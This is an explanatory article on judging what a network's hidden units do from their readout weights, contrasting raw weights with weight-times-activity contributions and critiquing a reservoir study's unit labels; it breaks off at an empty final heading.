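# Classifying hidden units by readout weight: output-specific, shared and peripheral units in trained networks

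## Hidden units, readout weights and the question of what a unit does

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units (also called nodes or neurons) connected by numerical weights. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The hidden units lie between the input units, which hold the data, and the output units, which hold the answer. Training data give target values only for the output units, so researchers have to work out after training what each hidden unit does.

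In a network with several outputs, classification by readout weight uses each hidden unit's connections to the outputs to judge which of them the unit contributes to. A unit is output-specific if it has a strong connection to one output and weak connections to the others, shared if it has strong connections to two or more outputs, and peripheral if all its connections to the outputs are weak. The method takes little work because the weights are available once training ends, but it is unclear whether they reveal what the units do.

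### The readout equation

Take a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, A and B. Let r_i stand for the activity of hidden unit i, and w_ki for its readout weight to output k, the number by which that output multiplies the unit's activity. If the last step is linear, each output is a weighted sum over the hidden units:

y_k = Σ_i w_ki r_i

The product w_ki r_i is the unit's contribution, the amount it adds directly to output k at that moment. With two outputs, an example of four units with invented numbers is enough to show every possible group.

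| Unit | Weight to A | Weight to B | Activity | Adds to A | Adds to B | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.025 | A-specific |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 1.0 | 0.100 | −0.800 | B-specific |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.120 | Shared |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.9 | 0.018 | −0.027 | Peripheral |

Output A is 0.708 and output B is −0.682. Units are sorted by the size of their weights, ignoring sign, because a unit that strongly lowers an output counts as much as one that strongly raises it. The table also hints at a problem with sorting by weight alone, which leaves out how active a unit is. Unit 3, classed as shared, has seven times as much weight to A as unit 2, classed as B-specific, but unit 2 is five times as active. As a result, unit 3 adds 0.140 to A and unit 2 adds 0.100.

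Researchers also have to choose a cut-off for a "large" weight, because the equation doesn't supply one. With two outputs there are four groups. With K outputs there are K specific groups, one peripheral group and 2^K − K − 1 kinds of shared unit, or 1,013 kinds for ten outputs. In networks with many outputs, "shared" can therefore cover units with very little in common.

The same weights can be read by unit or by output. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, arrange a network's input and readout weights in a table with one row for each hidden unit. Researchers can compare rows to look for groups of units with similar weights. Each column of readout weights describes an output and defines a direction in activity space, which has one axis for each unit's activity. The output responds only to changes in activity along that direction,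 so activity can change at right angles to every readout direction without affecting any output. Classification by readout weight uses the rows, although the equation is equally about the columns.

### Recurrent networks and reservoirs

The readout equation holds for both feedforward networks, where activity runs one way from input to output, and recurrent networks, where hidden units also feed one another. Tanaka, Yamane and colleagues (2019) explain in *Recent advances in physical reservoir computing* that feedforward networks suit data without an order in time, while recurrent networks suit sequences because their feedback connections carry traces of earlier inputs forward. Training those connections takes a lot of computation. In the early 2000s, two independent proposals, the echo state network and the liquid state machine, avoided this by keeping the recurrent weights fixed and training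 only the readout. This approach is commonly called reservoir computing, and the untrained recurrent part is the reservoir.

A standard rule for updating a reservoir from one time step to the next is

r(t+1) = (1 − a) r(t) + a f(W r(t) + W_in u(t))

Here r(t) lists the activities of all the hidden units at step t, and u(t) is the input. The matrix W holds the weights among the hidden units, and W_in holds the weights from the input to them. The function f is a fixed curve, traditionally the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps its result between −1 and 1. The leak rate a, which is above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how fast new activity replaces old. At a = 0.2, four fifths of a unit's activity carries over at each step and one fifth comes from the new sum.

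Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016), in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, built a fairly typical reservoir network. They connected 1,000 units at random, with a probability of 0.1 for each pair, and scaled W so that its largest eigenvalue had an absolute value of 0.9, which let activity persist without saturating. Eight output units read the reservoir, four for the gaze target and four for the touch target.

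Fitting the readout is then a regression problem. The researcher runs the reservoir on the training input and stores the hidden activities as the columns of a matrix R, one column for each time step, with the desired outputs in the matching columns of a matrix Y. Ridge regression finds the readout matrix W_out, which contains all the weights w_ki, by minimising

‖W_out R − Y‖² + λ‖W_out‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term is the total squared error. The second is a charge on large weights, at a price λ that the researcher chooses. The minimum has an exact formula:

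W_out = Y Rᵀ (R Rᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Y Rᵀ measures how closely each target varies with each hidden unit. R Rᵀ measures how closely the hidden units vary with one another, and its inverse corrects Y Rᵀ for that overlap. A unit's readout weight therefore depends on the other hidden units. Adding a second unit with similar activity will usually change the first unit's weight, even though the first unit behaves as before. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, note that the penalty makes the calculation better behaved when hidden activities correlate strongly, a condition in which the weights can be unstable.

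The formula also computes each output's row of W_out separately, so the targets for B do not affect the weights to A. Nothing in the fitting step favours a division of labour among the units. If output-specific units appear, they result from how the two targets relate to the units' activities, or from an earlier process that shaped the reservoir.

The whole procedure is fast. Huang, Kurths and Tang (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing*, took 0.357 seconds to fit the readout of a 3,000-dimensional reservoir and forecast a chaotic electronic circuit. Speed matters less for the classification than the fact that everything a conventional reservoir learns is in W_out. When all of a network's weights are trained, what the hidden units respond to also changes, so the readout weights hold only part of what the network has learned.

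### Why anyone wants the labels

One reason to classify hidden units is to make trained networks easier to explain. In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman point out that trained networks are hard to characterise because the information is spread over many weights and units, and because networks that learn the same problem arrive at different solutions. A short list of groups would be much easier to think about than a thousand weights, and it might stay the same across networks whose individual weights differ.

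Pruning is a more practical motive. A smaller network takes less compute to run and is easier to study, and units with weak readout weights to every output seem like obvious candidates for removal.

Other researchers want to compare a network with something outside it. Neuroscientists have long hoped to find functional types of neuron, a hope that Ostojic and Fusi trace to an analogy between neurons and building blocks, each kind with its own function to discover. Enel and colleagues compared the activity of their reservoir with recordings from the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys that had performed the same task. A network can also be compared with a modelled system. *Emergent E-I Structure in Performance-Evolved Reservoir Networks of Neuronal Population Dynamics* (Yadav, 2026), for example, sorts reservoir units into exactly the four groups of the table, with an excitatory and an inhibitory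 population as the two outputs. Such work relies more heavily on the labels being right than pruning does. A mistaken deletion shows up at once as a larger error, but a mistaken claim that a network mirrors a brain need not affect the network's performance.

### Patterns, mixtures and lesions

Distributed representation is the main reason to doubt that single units have roles at all. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast it with local representation, which gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. Hinton and his colleagues thought this still allowed specialisation on a larger scale, an arrangement they call "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Mental images and sentence structures,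 for instance, could occupy different modules, with distributed patterns inside each.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), named after hypothetical neurons that each stand for a single concept, gives a brief counting argument for expecting such sharing. A network with more independent concepts than units cannot give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Concepts then often spread over several units, and units often take part in several concepts.

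The corresponding property of a single unit is mixed selectivity, which means that the unit responds to combinations of several variables, such as the position of a target together with whether the last choice earned a reward. Neuroscientists have found mixed selectivity across the brain. Enel and colleagues found it in their reservoir even though the recurrent weights were untrained, and it arises there because random connections mix present inputs with traces of past ones.

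A unit with mixed selectivity is not necessarily a shared unit, because selectivity depends on what drives the unit, not on which outputs its activity reaches. A unit that responds to five variables may still have a large readout weight to A and none to B. Ostojic and Fusi describe networks that must report one of two stimulus features, depending on a context signal. When training effectively changes only the output weights, the hidden units continue to respond to random mixtures of the two features, but they fall into separate populations that can be identified only by comparing each unit's input weights with its output weight.

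Ablation, or lesioning, means silencing a unit, a group of units or a direction of activity and measuring what the network can no longer do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) silenced the neurons most important for one task and measured the drop in accuracy on other tasks. It excluded the task used to select the neurons, because a drop there was expected.

A single ablation that harms function A and spares function B is weak evidence that the two are separate, because A may just be more fragile. A double dissociation adds a second ablation, in a different place, that harms B and spares A. Neuropsychologists took this pattern in patients with brain damage as evidence that two abilities depend on separable machinery. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard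 for modularity in neuroscience. They add that researchers often settle for selectivity, which shows what a unit responds to but not whether the network needs the unit. They also distinguish separability from distribution. Two computations can be spread over every unit in a network and still be separable, provided they use different directions of activity.

### Four views of a unit's role

These ideas lead to different accounts of what a unit's role is.

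- A unit's role lies in its outgoing connections, which Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, named its "projective field" and thought as important to consider as the inputs that excite it.
- A unit's role lies in its contribution, weight times activity, because, as Sanger argued in the 1989 work that Shultz and Elman extend, a large weight adds little if the unit behind it is barely active.
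- A unit's role is whatever the network loses when someone silences the unit.
- Functions belong to subspaces, meaning sets of directions in the activity of the whole population, and a single unit need not have a role of its own.

The four accounts agree when a unit has one large readout weight, is active throughout the task, has no neighbours with similar activity and feeds only the outputs. Its weight, its contribution and the damage from removing it then all indicate the same output, and the relevant direction of activity lies along the unit's own axis. Units in real networks seldom meet all these conditions, and the accounts then disagree on four questions.

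1. Do readout weights identify a role when units are correlated? If two units carry nearly the same signal, very different pairs of weights can produce almost the same output, and a label that rests on the weights may owe more to the regression than to the units.
2. Do the groups differ from what chance and the choice of cut-off would produce? Any set of weights will yield some specific, some shared and some peripheral units, even if the weights to A and the weights to B have nothing to do with each other.
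3. Are weakly read units really peripheral? In a recurrent network a unit can matter a great deal to an output it barely touches, by driving the units that the output does read.
4. Does training produce the same division each time? If a second network learns the same task equally well with quite different proportions of specific and shared units, the division is a fact about one network, and it would be hard to argue that the task required it.

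## The view that outgoing weights show a unit's role

The case for judging a hidden unit by its outgoing weights rests on the readout equation, in which the weighted sum over the hidden units is all that an output receives. If one unit's activity rises slightly while the others hold still, output k changes by w_ki times the rise, or in the notation of calculus

∂y_k/∂r_i = w_ki

When a unit's outgoing weight to an output is zero, the unit can respond to anything without directly affecting that output. Two units with identical activity can also have different roles if one has a weight only to output A and the other only to output B, and recording their activity would not reveal the difference.

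A small vision network from the 1980s is still a good argument for this view. Lehky and Sejnowski used it to introduce the idea of the projective field, and *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) describes it in more detail. The network estimated a surface's curvature from the shading in an image. It had 122 input units, which responded to light much as cells in the retina do, then 27 hidden units, then 24 output units tuned to different orientations and curvatures. After about 40,000 training trials on 2,000 images, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

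Most of the hidden units developed oriented receptive fields, meaning that they responded most strongly to a bar of light at a particular angle. The training images contained no sharp edges, so these units could not have been learning to detect edges, the function neuroscientists generally attributed to neurons with such fields. Sejnowski and Lehky instead inferred the units' functions from their connections to the output layer. Some units had weights that varied with the direction in which the surface curved most and hardly at all with the amount of curvature. Others had weights that separated convex from concave surfaces and depended little on direction. A few, with circular receptive fields, distinguished the larger of the surface's two main curvatures from the smaller. Sejnowski and Lehky concluded that they could identify a hidden unit's function only by examining its outputs.

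The same network also supports the idea of a peripheral unit. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance. The surplus units ended up with no useful role, and Sejnowski and Lehky could remove them without any loss.

They held a weaker version of the view. They described the projective field as the information missing from an account based on receptive fields, which makes it an addition to that account. They also had to know what each output unit stood for before they could interpret the weights, and they suspected that some units worked in combinations that could not be found by examining units one at a time. Their network was feedforward with a single hidden layer, so a hidden unit's weights to the outputs were its entire projective field, whereas in a reservoir they are only part of it.

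### Sorting the units

Sejnowski and Lehky sorted their units by looking at a diagram of the weights. A larger study needs a rule, and a simple one has four steps.

1. Take the absolute value of every readout weight.
2. Divide it by the largest absolute weight to the same output.
3. Count the weight as large if the result reaches a chosen cut-off.
4. Label the unit specific if it has one large weight, shared if it has two or more, and peripheral if it has none.

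The division in step 2 puts the outputs on a common scale. If one target has values ten times as big as the other's, its readout weights will tend to be ten times as big too, and without the division its units would dominate the classification. However, the division also makes the scaled weights depend on the largest weight to each output, so a single unusually large weight to E makes every other weight to E look small.

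The table applies the rule, with a cut-off of 0.3, to five invented units that have weights to outputs E and I. The largest weight is 0.90 to E and 0.80 to I. The last three columns give measures that do not use the cut-off.

| Unit | Weights to E, I | Scaled sizes | Group | Length | Angle | Effective outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.05 | 1.00, 0.06 | E-specific | 1.00 | 4° | 1.01 |
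| 2 | 0.10, −0.80 | 0.11, 1.00 | I-specific | 1.01 | 84° | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.63 | Shared | 0.91 | 43° | 1.99 |
| 4 | 0.08, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.08 | Peripheral | 0.12 | 40° | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.39, 0.25 | E-specific | 0.46 | 33° | 1.71 |

The labels of the first four units are uncontroversial. Unit 5 is E-specific only because the cut-off of 0.3 falls between its two scaled weights. It would be shared at a cut-off of 0.2 and peripheral at 0.4.

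Treating the two scaled sizes as the legs of a right triangle keeps the information that the label discards. If a is the scaled size for E and b the one for I, the length √(a² + b²) measures how strongly the unit connects to the outputs overall, and the angle arctan(b/a) measures how that connection divides between them. An angle of 0° means E alone, 90° means I alone, and 45° means both equally. Unit 5, at 33°, is closer to an even split than to pure E, although its label suggests the opposite.

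With more than two outputs there is no single angle, and the 2^K groups that the cut-off rule allows for K outputs can soon outnumber the units. The effective number of outputs is more manageable:

n_eff = (Σ_k w_k²)² / Σ_k w_k⁴

Here w_k is the unit's scaled weight to output k. A unit with equal weights to m outputs and none to the others gets exactly m, and uneven weights give values in between. The measure does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so unit 4, whose weights are tiny, scores 1.94, almost the same as unit 3. Anyone who uses the effective number therefore also needs the length to tell peripheral units from shared ones.

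### A reservoir grown to imitate two populations

Yadav used the four groups to ask whether a network trained only to predict a system would come to resemble it inside. The system was the Wilson-Cowan model, a standard description of how an excitatory population of neurons, with average activity E, interacts with an inhibitory one, with average activity I:

τ_E dE/dt = −E + S_E(w_EE E − w_EI I + s(t))

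τ_I dI/dt = −I + S_I(w_IE E − w_II I)

S_E and S_I are S-shaped curves, and s(t) is an outside stimulus that arrives in pulses. The first subscript of each weight indicates the receiving population and the second the sending population, so w_EI is how strongly the inhibitory population suppresses the excitatory one. Yadav set w_EE to 13, w_EI and w_IE to 10, and w_II to zero. The time constants τ_E and τ_I were 10 and 5, so the inhibitory population was faster. The reservoir received only the pulses and had to produce both E(t) and I(t).

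An ordinary reservoir is random, so there is no reason to expect its layout to resemble anything. Yadav instead grew each reservoir with performance-dependent network evolution, a method from *Evolution beats random chance* (Yadav, Sinha and Stender, 2024). The method starts with 25 sparsely connected units and proceeds by trial and error.

- To add a unit, the algorithm draws a candidate with one to five random connections to existing units and weights between −1 and 1. It also draws a gain between 0.01 and 1, which sets the unit's sensitivity, so that equal readout weights need not mean equal effects.
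- Three separate chances of one half decide whether the candidate receives the stimulus, whether output E may read it and whether output I may read it. Before any fitting, about a quarter of candidates are therefore open to E alone, a quarter to I alone, a quarter to both and a quarter to neither.
- The candidate stays only if the prediction error falls for both outputs. Otherwise the algorithm draws another, up to 25 times.
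- Once either error drops below the target, pruning begins. The algorithm tries removing randomly chosen units, with up to a fifth as many attempts as there are units, and a removal stands if neither error rises.

Growth stops when both errors fall to 0.5% of the variance of their targets, or after 200 steps. Yadav ran the process ten times and ended with networks of 66 ± 17 units.

Yadav trained the networks on pairs of pulses, and they predicted well. They followed both populations closely for a pulse of amplitude 2.35, which was absent from training. At 3.15, slightly above the strongest training pulse, their predicted peaks varied more from run to run. The networks could also handle single pulses and sequences of three without retraining.

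The sorting gave these averages over the ten runs, with the peripheral row found by subtraction:

| Group | Units | Share of network |
|---|---|---|
| E-specific | 12.2 ± 4.2 | about 19% |
| I-specific | 14.9 ± 4.5 | about 23% |
| Shared | 13.9 ± 6.3 | about 20% |
| Peripheral | about 25 | about 38% |

In Yadav's definitions, a specific unit contributes "primarily" to one output, a shared unit contributes "significantly" to both, and a peripheral unit contributes only weakly. The paper gives no numerical cut-offs for these terms, so readers can't repeat the sorting from the paper alone, although Yadav has also published the code. The paper bases the groups on "readout weight contributions", which could mean the weights themselves or the weights multiplied by activity.

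Yadav attributes the group sizes to the Wilson-Cowan model. In this interpretation, I-specific units slightly outnumber E-specific ones because the faster inhibitory population is harder to represent, and shared units are numerous because the two populations are tightly coupled. Because the proportions stay similar across network sizes, Yadav takes them to be a property of the task.

The first of these explanations may be unnecessary. The two averages differ by 2.7 units, and each count varies by more than 4 between runs. If the counts vary independently, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance, though comparing the counts within each run might give a more precise estimate. The existence of all four groups is not a discovery either, because the outputs that can read each unit are chosen at random, which produces candidates for every group.

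The growth rule also complicates the labels, because it adds a candidate unit only if the unit reduces both errors. A candidate that has no direct connection to output I can reduce I's error only by changing the activity of units that do. Some units classified as E-specific may therefore have been added partly because they reduced I's error.

In a drawing of one typical network, the E-specific and I-specific units are interleaved, which Yadav takes as a sign of a distributed solution. The drawing is weak evidence because reservoir units have no physical positions and another layout could look quite different. The shortest paths from E-specific to I-specific units were about as long as those in the other direction, which is a firmer result. Yadav concludes that the networks' wiring did not copy the model's fast excitation and delayed inhibition.

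### Do the connections match the model?

The study's most ambitious claim concerns the signs of the recurrent connections. Yadav averaged the weights within and between the two groups labeled "specific" in the paper and compared the results with the Wilson-Cowan model.

| Connection | Sign in the model | Average in the grown networks |
|---|---|---|
| E→E | positive | +0.024 |
| E→I | negative | −0.124 |
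| I→E | positive | +0.073 |
| I→I | zero | −0.139 |

Yadav counts three matches out of four and sees the fourth as a new pattern resembling inhibition among real cortical interneurons. That count is right if "E→I" names the receiver first, as the subscripts in the equations do. But in the same paper's analysis of individual connections, the arrow runs from sender to receiver. If it does here too, the model requires E→I to be positive and I→E to be negative, so only E→E matches.

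The evidence for the new pattern is that I-specific units inhibited each other more strongly than they inhibited E-specific units in nine of the ten runs, with average weight sizes of 0.47 and 0.31. These figures seem to cover only inhibitory connections. Negative weights drawn evenly between −1 and 0 have an average size of 0.5, so if that is right, the growth process would produce roughly 0.47 without any selection, and only the 0.31 needs explaining.

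A more basic difficulty comes from the hyperbolic tangent, which Yadav used as the activation function. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), a unit in the reservoir will have the opposite activity at every step if the signs of its readout weights and of every weight connecting it to the input or to another unit are reversed. Its outgoing weights have also changed sign, so the two changes cancel, and the rest of the network and both outputs behave exactly as before. The unit keeps its label because the sizes of its readout weights are the same, yet every connection between it and the other units has switched between excitatory and inhibitory.

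Both sets of signs therefore give the same prediction error. A fair comparison would first have to orient the units, for example by flipping any E-specific unit whose weight to E is negative and any I-specific unit whose weight to I is negative. The paper describes no such step. Without it, a match in sign may reflect the algorithm's random draw of weights more than the Wilson-Cowan model. Three independent signs, each with an even chance of matching, would all match one time in eight.

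### What unsigned labels hide

The sign of a readout weight is easier to interpret when a unit's activity can't be negative, as with the rectified linear function (ReLU), which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit with a positive readout weight can then only raise the output, and one with a negative weight can only lower it.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found a clear division of this kind. They trained a network with 32 hidden units to evaluate two logical formulas over the same 32 true-or-false variables. Each formula was true if at least one of its eight clauses was true, and each clause required four particular variables to all be true. The network had one output for each formula and got both right on 97.3% of test cases.

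Its hidden units split fairly evenly into three types. One type had a positive weight to the first output that was larger than its weight to the second, and another had the reverse. In both, the weight to the other output was usually much smaller and tended to be slightly above zero. The remaining 12 units had negative weights to both outputs, and their activity counted as evidence that a formula was false.

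The units' input weights also support the outgoing-weight view. Adler and colleagues arranged each unit's input weights by the clauses of one formula, to see whether the four variables in a clause shared a pattern. For some units with a positive weight to that formula's output, the input weights looked random. In every such case, the unit had a significantly larger weight to the other output, and its input weights showed a pattern when arranged by the other formula's clauses. The larger readout weight therefore correctly identified the formula that the unit helped to compute.

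A rule that ignores sign would miss much of this. If the 12 negative units have large enough weights, it classifies them as shared, just like a unit that raises both outputs. If the rule keeps the sign, each weight can be large and positive, large and negative, or small, which gives 3^K groups for K outputs instead of 2^K. With two outputs there are nine groups, four of which are kinds of shared unit. In a tanh network, flipping a unit's sign reverses both of its readout weights, so the only remaining distinction among shared units is whether they push the outputs in the same direction or in opposite directions. That distinction would be useful in an excitatory-inhibitory model.

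The three types did not carry over neatly when Adler and colleagues added a third formula. The new network got all three formulas right on 95.05% of test cases, but only three or four of its 32 units had negative weights to every output. Each output had about nine units that supported it with positive weights. A few units did not clearly belong to any output, and one of these added a small positive value whatever the input. Adler and colleagues suspect that networks with fewer outputs use more units for negative evidence than they need. Each result comes from a single network, so the exact counts may not mean much, but this sort of task evidently does not require the large negative group found in the first network.

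### When every output reads every unit

Sorting by readout weight works best when most of the weights are small. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied a network where most are not small. It had 100 inputs, three on at a time, and 1,000 hidden ReLU units. The network had one output for each pair of inputs, which had to indicate whether both were on. Newgas found that every hidden unit contributed to every output, even in networks with enough hidden units to give each pair its own.

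The units have different roles, but a unit's role depends on its input weights and changes from one output to the next. Each unit's input weights take two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes. The table shows the activity of a unit in each class, with a constant of 0.05 added to its sum and all other inputs ignored.

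| Class | Weights from the pair | Both off | First on | Second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output adds the average activity of classes A and C, subtracts that of B1 and B2, and multiplies the difference by four. This gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Averaging over many units in each class reduces the noise from inputs not shown in the table.

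By the cut-off rule, practically every unit in this network is shared, so the label doesn't help tell units apart. Weight size is also misleading. The four classes have about the same total readout weight, so units in a small class need larger individual weights. At the typical values, class A contains nine sixteenths of the units and class C one sixteenth, so a class A unit's weight is roughly a ninth of a class C unit's. A cut-off of 0.3 would count the class A weight as small, even though class A supplies the whole answer when both inputs are on.

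Units can also be sorted by their input weights. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) put units in the same module when their activities rise and fall together. They found that in feedforward networks, a unit's incoming weights determine its module. Two units with the same inputs would then be in the same module even if one fed only E and the other only I.

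## The view that weight must be multiplied by activity

Suppose two hidden units feed the same output. The first has a readout weight of 0.08, and its activity has a standard deviation of 10 across the inputs. The second has a weight of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying weight by standard deviation gives 0.8 for the first unit and 0.045 for the second. The first unit would count as peripheral under a weight cut-off of 0.3, although it moves the output about 18 times as much as the second.

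The calculation uses the spread of a unit's activity because a unit whose activity never changes adds the same amount to an output for every input and could be replaced by a constant. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves that a unit fixed at a constant value can be removed entirely by adding the constant times each outgoing weight to the next layer's biases. Biases are the fixed numbers that units add to their sums.

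### Sanger's contribution analysis

Sanger's 1989 method is called contribution analysis. Its original definition of a contribution, which Shultz and Elman restate, has a third factor besides weight and activity, the sign of the target:

c_kip = w_ki r_ip sign(t_kp)

Here p indexes the input patterns, r_ip is the activity of hidden unit i for pattern p, and t_kp is the correct value of output k for that pattern. The result is positive when the unit pushes the output towards the correct answer and negative when it pushes the output away from it.

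Sanger tried the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. The contributions form a three-dimensional array of outputs by hidden units by input patterns, which is too large to read directly, so Sanger took two-dimensional slices. A slice for one output shows how the hidden units contribute to it, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to. Sanger then used principal components analysis (PCA) to reduce each slice to a few components, the combinations of its entries that account for most of the variation.

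Shultz and Elman adapted the method to networks built by cascade-correlation, an algorithm that adds hidden units one at a time, each in its own layer. Every input and hidden unit in these networks connects directly to the outputs, so analyzing the hidden units alone would miss much of what determines the output. They used a single table with all the output weights, including those from the inputs, along one side and the input patterns along the other. Their targets were −0.5 and +0.5, so doubling a target gave its sign as −1 or +1.

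Shultz and Elman studied three problems. In continuous XOR, the network receives two numbers and must give a positive output if exactly one is above 0.5. In comparative arithmetic, it must classify a sum or a product as greater than, less than or equal to another number. In the two-spirals problem, it must classify points by which of two interlocking spirals they lie on. Comparative arithmetic had three versions (addition, multiplication and both), so there were five tasks in total, and they trained three networks on each.

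The networks differed in how many hidden units they recruited and in which units loaded on which component. In continuous XOR, the hidden units jointly separated the four quadrants of the input space, and no single unit had a clear role. In the addition networks, the hidden unit mainly separated equal from unequal answers. The same distinctions recurred across networks. All three XOR networks separated positive from negative answers, and all three networks that both added and multiplied separated the two operations as well as the types of answer. On the spirals, the points with extreme scores formed an hourglass shape in every network, but its orientation varied.

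### Dropping the sign of the target

In the evidence from XOR, a component that separates positive from negative answers could come partly from the analysis, because multiplying contributions by the sign of the target puts the correct answers into the data. A bias, for example, acts like a unit whose activity is always 1, so its contribution after this step is the target's sign times a constant.

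Multiplying by the target's sign caused a different problem on the spirals. Each point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other, and the networks' contributions for the two points were equal and opposite. Because the targets were opposite too, the multiplication made the two points look identical and erased the distinction the networks had learned.

Shultz and Elman suggested leaving the sign out, and Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, found the results more informative without it. Another reason to omit it is that a network has no access to the target while it computes an answer. But without the sign, a contribution doesn't show whether a unit helps or hinders.

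PCA on correlations first divides each contribution by its spread, which is the size of the weight times the spread of the activity, so the weight cancels and only the pattern of activity remains. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane used covariances instead, which keep the weights in. In a continuous XOR network, the largest component, with 44.3% of the variance, separated positive from negative answers, and two others followed the two inputs. The targets no longer entered the data, which answers the worry about the earlier XOR result. In a two-spirals network, two components together placed all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral correctly, where the earlier analyses had found no separation.

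These are small problems, and the main evidence for each refinement is that its plots were easier to interpret. But the argument about correlations does not depend on the plots, because an analysis that divides out the weights cannot show what the weights do.

### The same network with different weights

Networks of ReLU units provide a stronger argument against raw weights. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) adds that this requires each connection to have its own weight and the network to have no normalisation layers, which would themselves rescale activity. The rescaling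 does affect later training, because it alters how fast the incoming weights change relative to the outgoing weights.

The table shows three versions of one invented unit. Each version has a single input of 0.5, and the labels come from a fixed cut-off of 0.3 on the raw weights.

| c | Incoming weight, bias | Activity | Weights to A, B | Adds to A, B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2 | 0.60, 0.20 | 1.2, 0.4 | A-specific |
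| 10 | 20, 10 | 20 | 0.06, 0.02 | 1.2, 0.4 | Peripheral |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1 | 1.20, 0.40 | 1.2, 0.4 | Shared |

The three versions behave identically for every input, yet they get three different labels. The peripheral label is the most vulnerable to rescaling, since a large enough c will make any ReLU unit peripheral. The ratio of the weights is three to one in every row, so rescaling changes a measure of a unit's overall readout size but not a measure of how the unit divides its influence between outputs.

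Asiaee tested how much this matters for choosing which units to keep, using three scores. The first was the variance of a unit's activity times the sum of its squared outgoing weights, which equals the summed variance of its contributions to all the outputs. The other two were the variance of the activity alone and the size of the weights alone. Asiaee used each score to keep half of the 256 units in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, then rescaled the units by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and chose again. The overlap between the two selections is the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

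| Score | Overlap after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Variance of contributions | 1.000 |
| Variance of activity | 0.346 |
| Size of weights | 0.359 |
| Random choice | 0.333 |

Rescaling by such factors is an artificial test, and ordinary training may not produce differences that large. Without rescaling, the contribution score had only a small advantage over activity variance. When Asiaee kept half the channels in the last layer of a different classifier, ResNet-56, without retraining it, accuracy was 53.4% with the contribution score and 52.6% with activity variance. With three quarters of the channels kept, activity variance did very slightly better. The rescaling argument shows that raw size has no fixed meaning in a ReLU network, but raw size may still be informative in some trained networks.

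### Gains in the evolved reservoirs

The exact rescaling fails for the tanh units in Yadav's reservoirs because tanh levels off. The reservoirs still had a similar problem, because the units' gains in the finished networks covered nearly the whole range from 0.01 to 1.

Two units can have the same incoming sum, 0.5, but different gains, 1 and 0.01. If the gain multiplies the sum before the tanh, their activities are 0.462 and 0.005. The low-gain unit then needs a readout weight about 92 times as large to add the same amount to an output. If the gain multiplies the result of the tanh instead, the factor is exactly 100.

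Ridge regression can discourage such large weights, but Yadav set the penalty to only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With no penalty, dividing one unit's activity by 92 at the readout would multiply its fitted weights by 92 and leave every prediction unchanged. A large readout weight in these networks may therefore reflect the unit's low gain more than its importance. If the classification divides by the largest weight to each output, one low-gain unit could also put many others below the cut-off.

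Leaving out activity does only limited damage to the classification. Neither output is allowed to read about a quarter of the candidate units, so those units have weights of zero whatever their gain. If the finished networks kept that proportion, these units make up 25 of the 38 percentage points in the peripheral group, and gain could have affected only the remaining third of the group. Gain also multiplies a unit's contributions to E and I equally, so it cannot turn a unit that favours E into one that favours I. The problem disappears if Yadav's "readout weight contributions" already include activity. If they do not, multiplying each weight by the spread of the unit's activity would correct the sizes.

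Multiplying weight by activity doesn't change a unit's balance between two outputs if both are evaluated on the same inputs. The unit's activity is the same for both outputs, so the ratio of its contributions equals the ratio of its weights. The balance can change when the outputs are tested on different trials. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.5 to both A and B, and its activity has a spread of 2 on trials that test A but only 0.1 on trials that test B. Its contribution then has a spread of 1.0 for A and 0.05 for B, which makes it A-specific by contribution even though its equal weights would classify it as shared.

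### When a contribution equals the effect of removal

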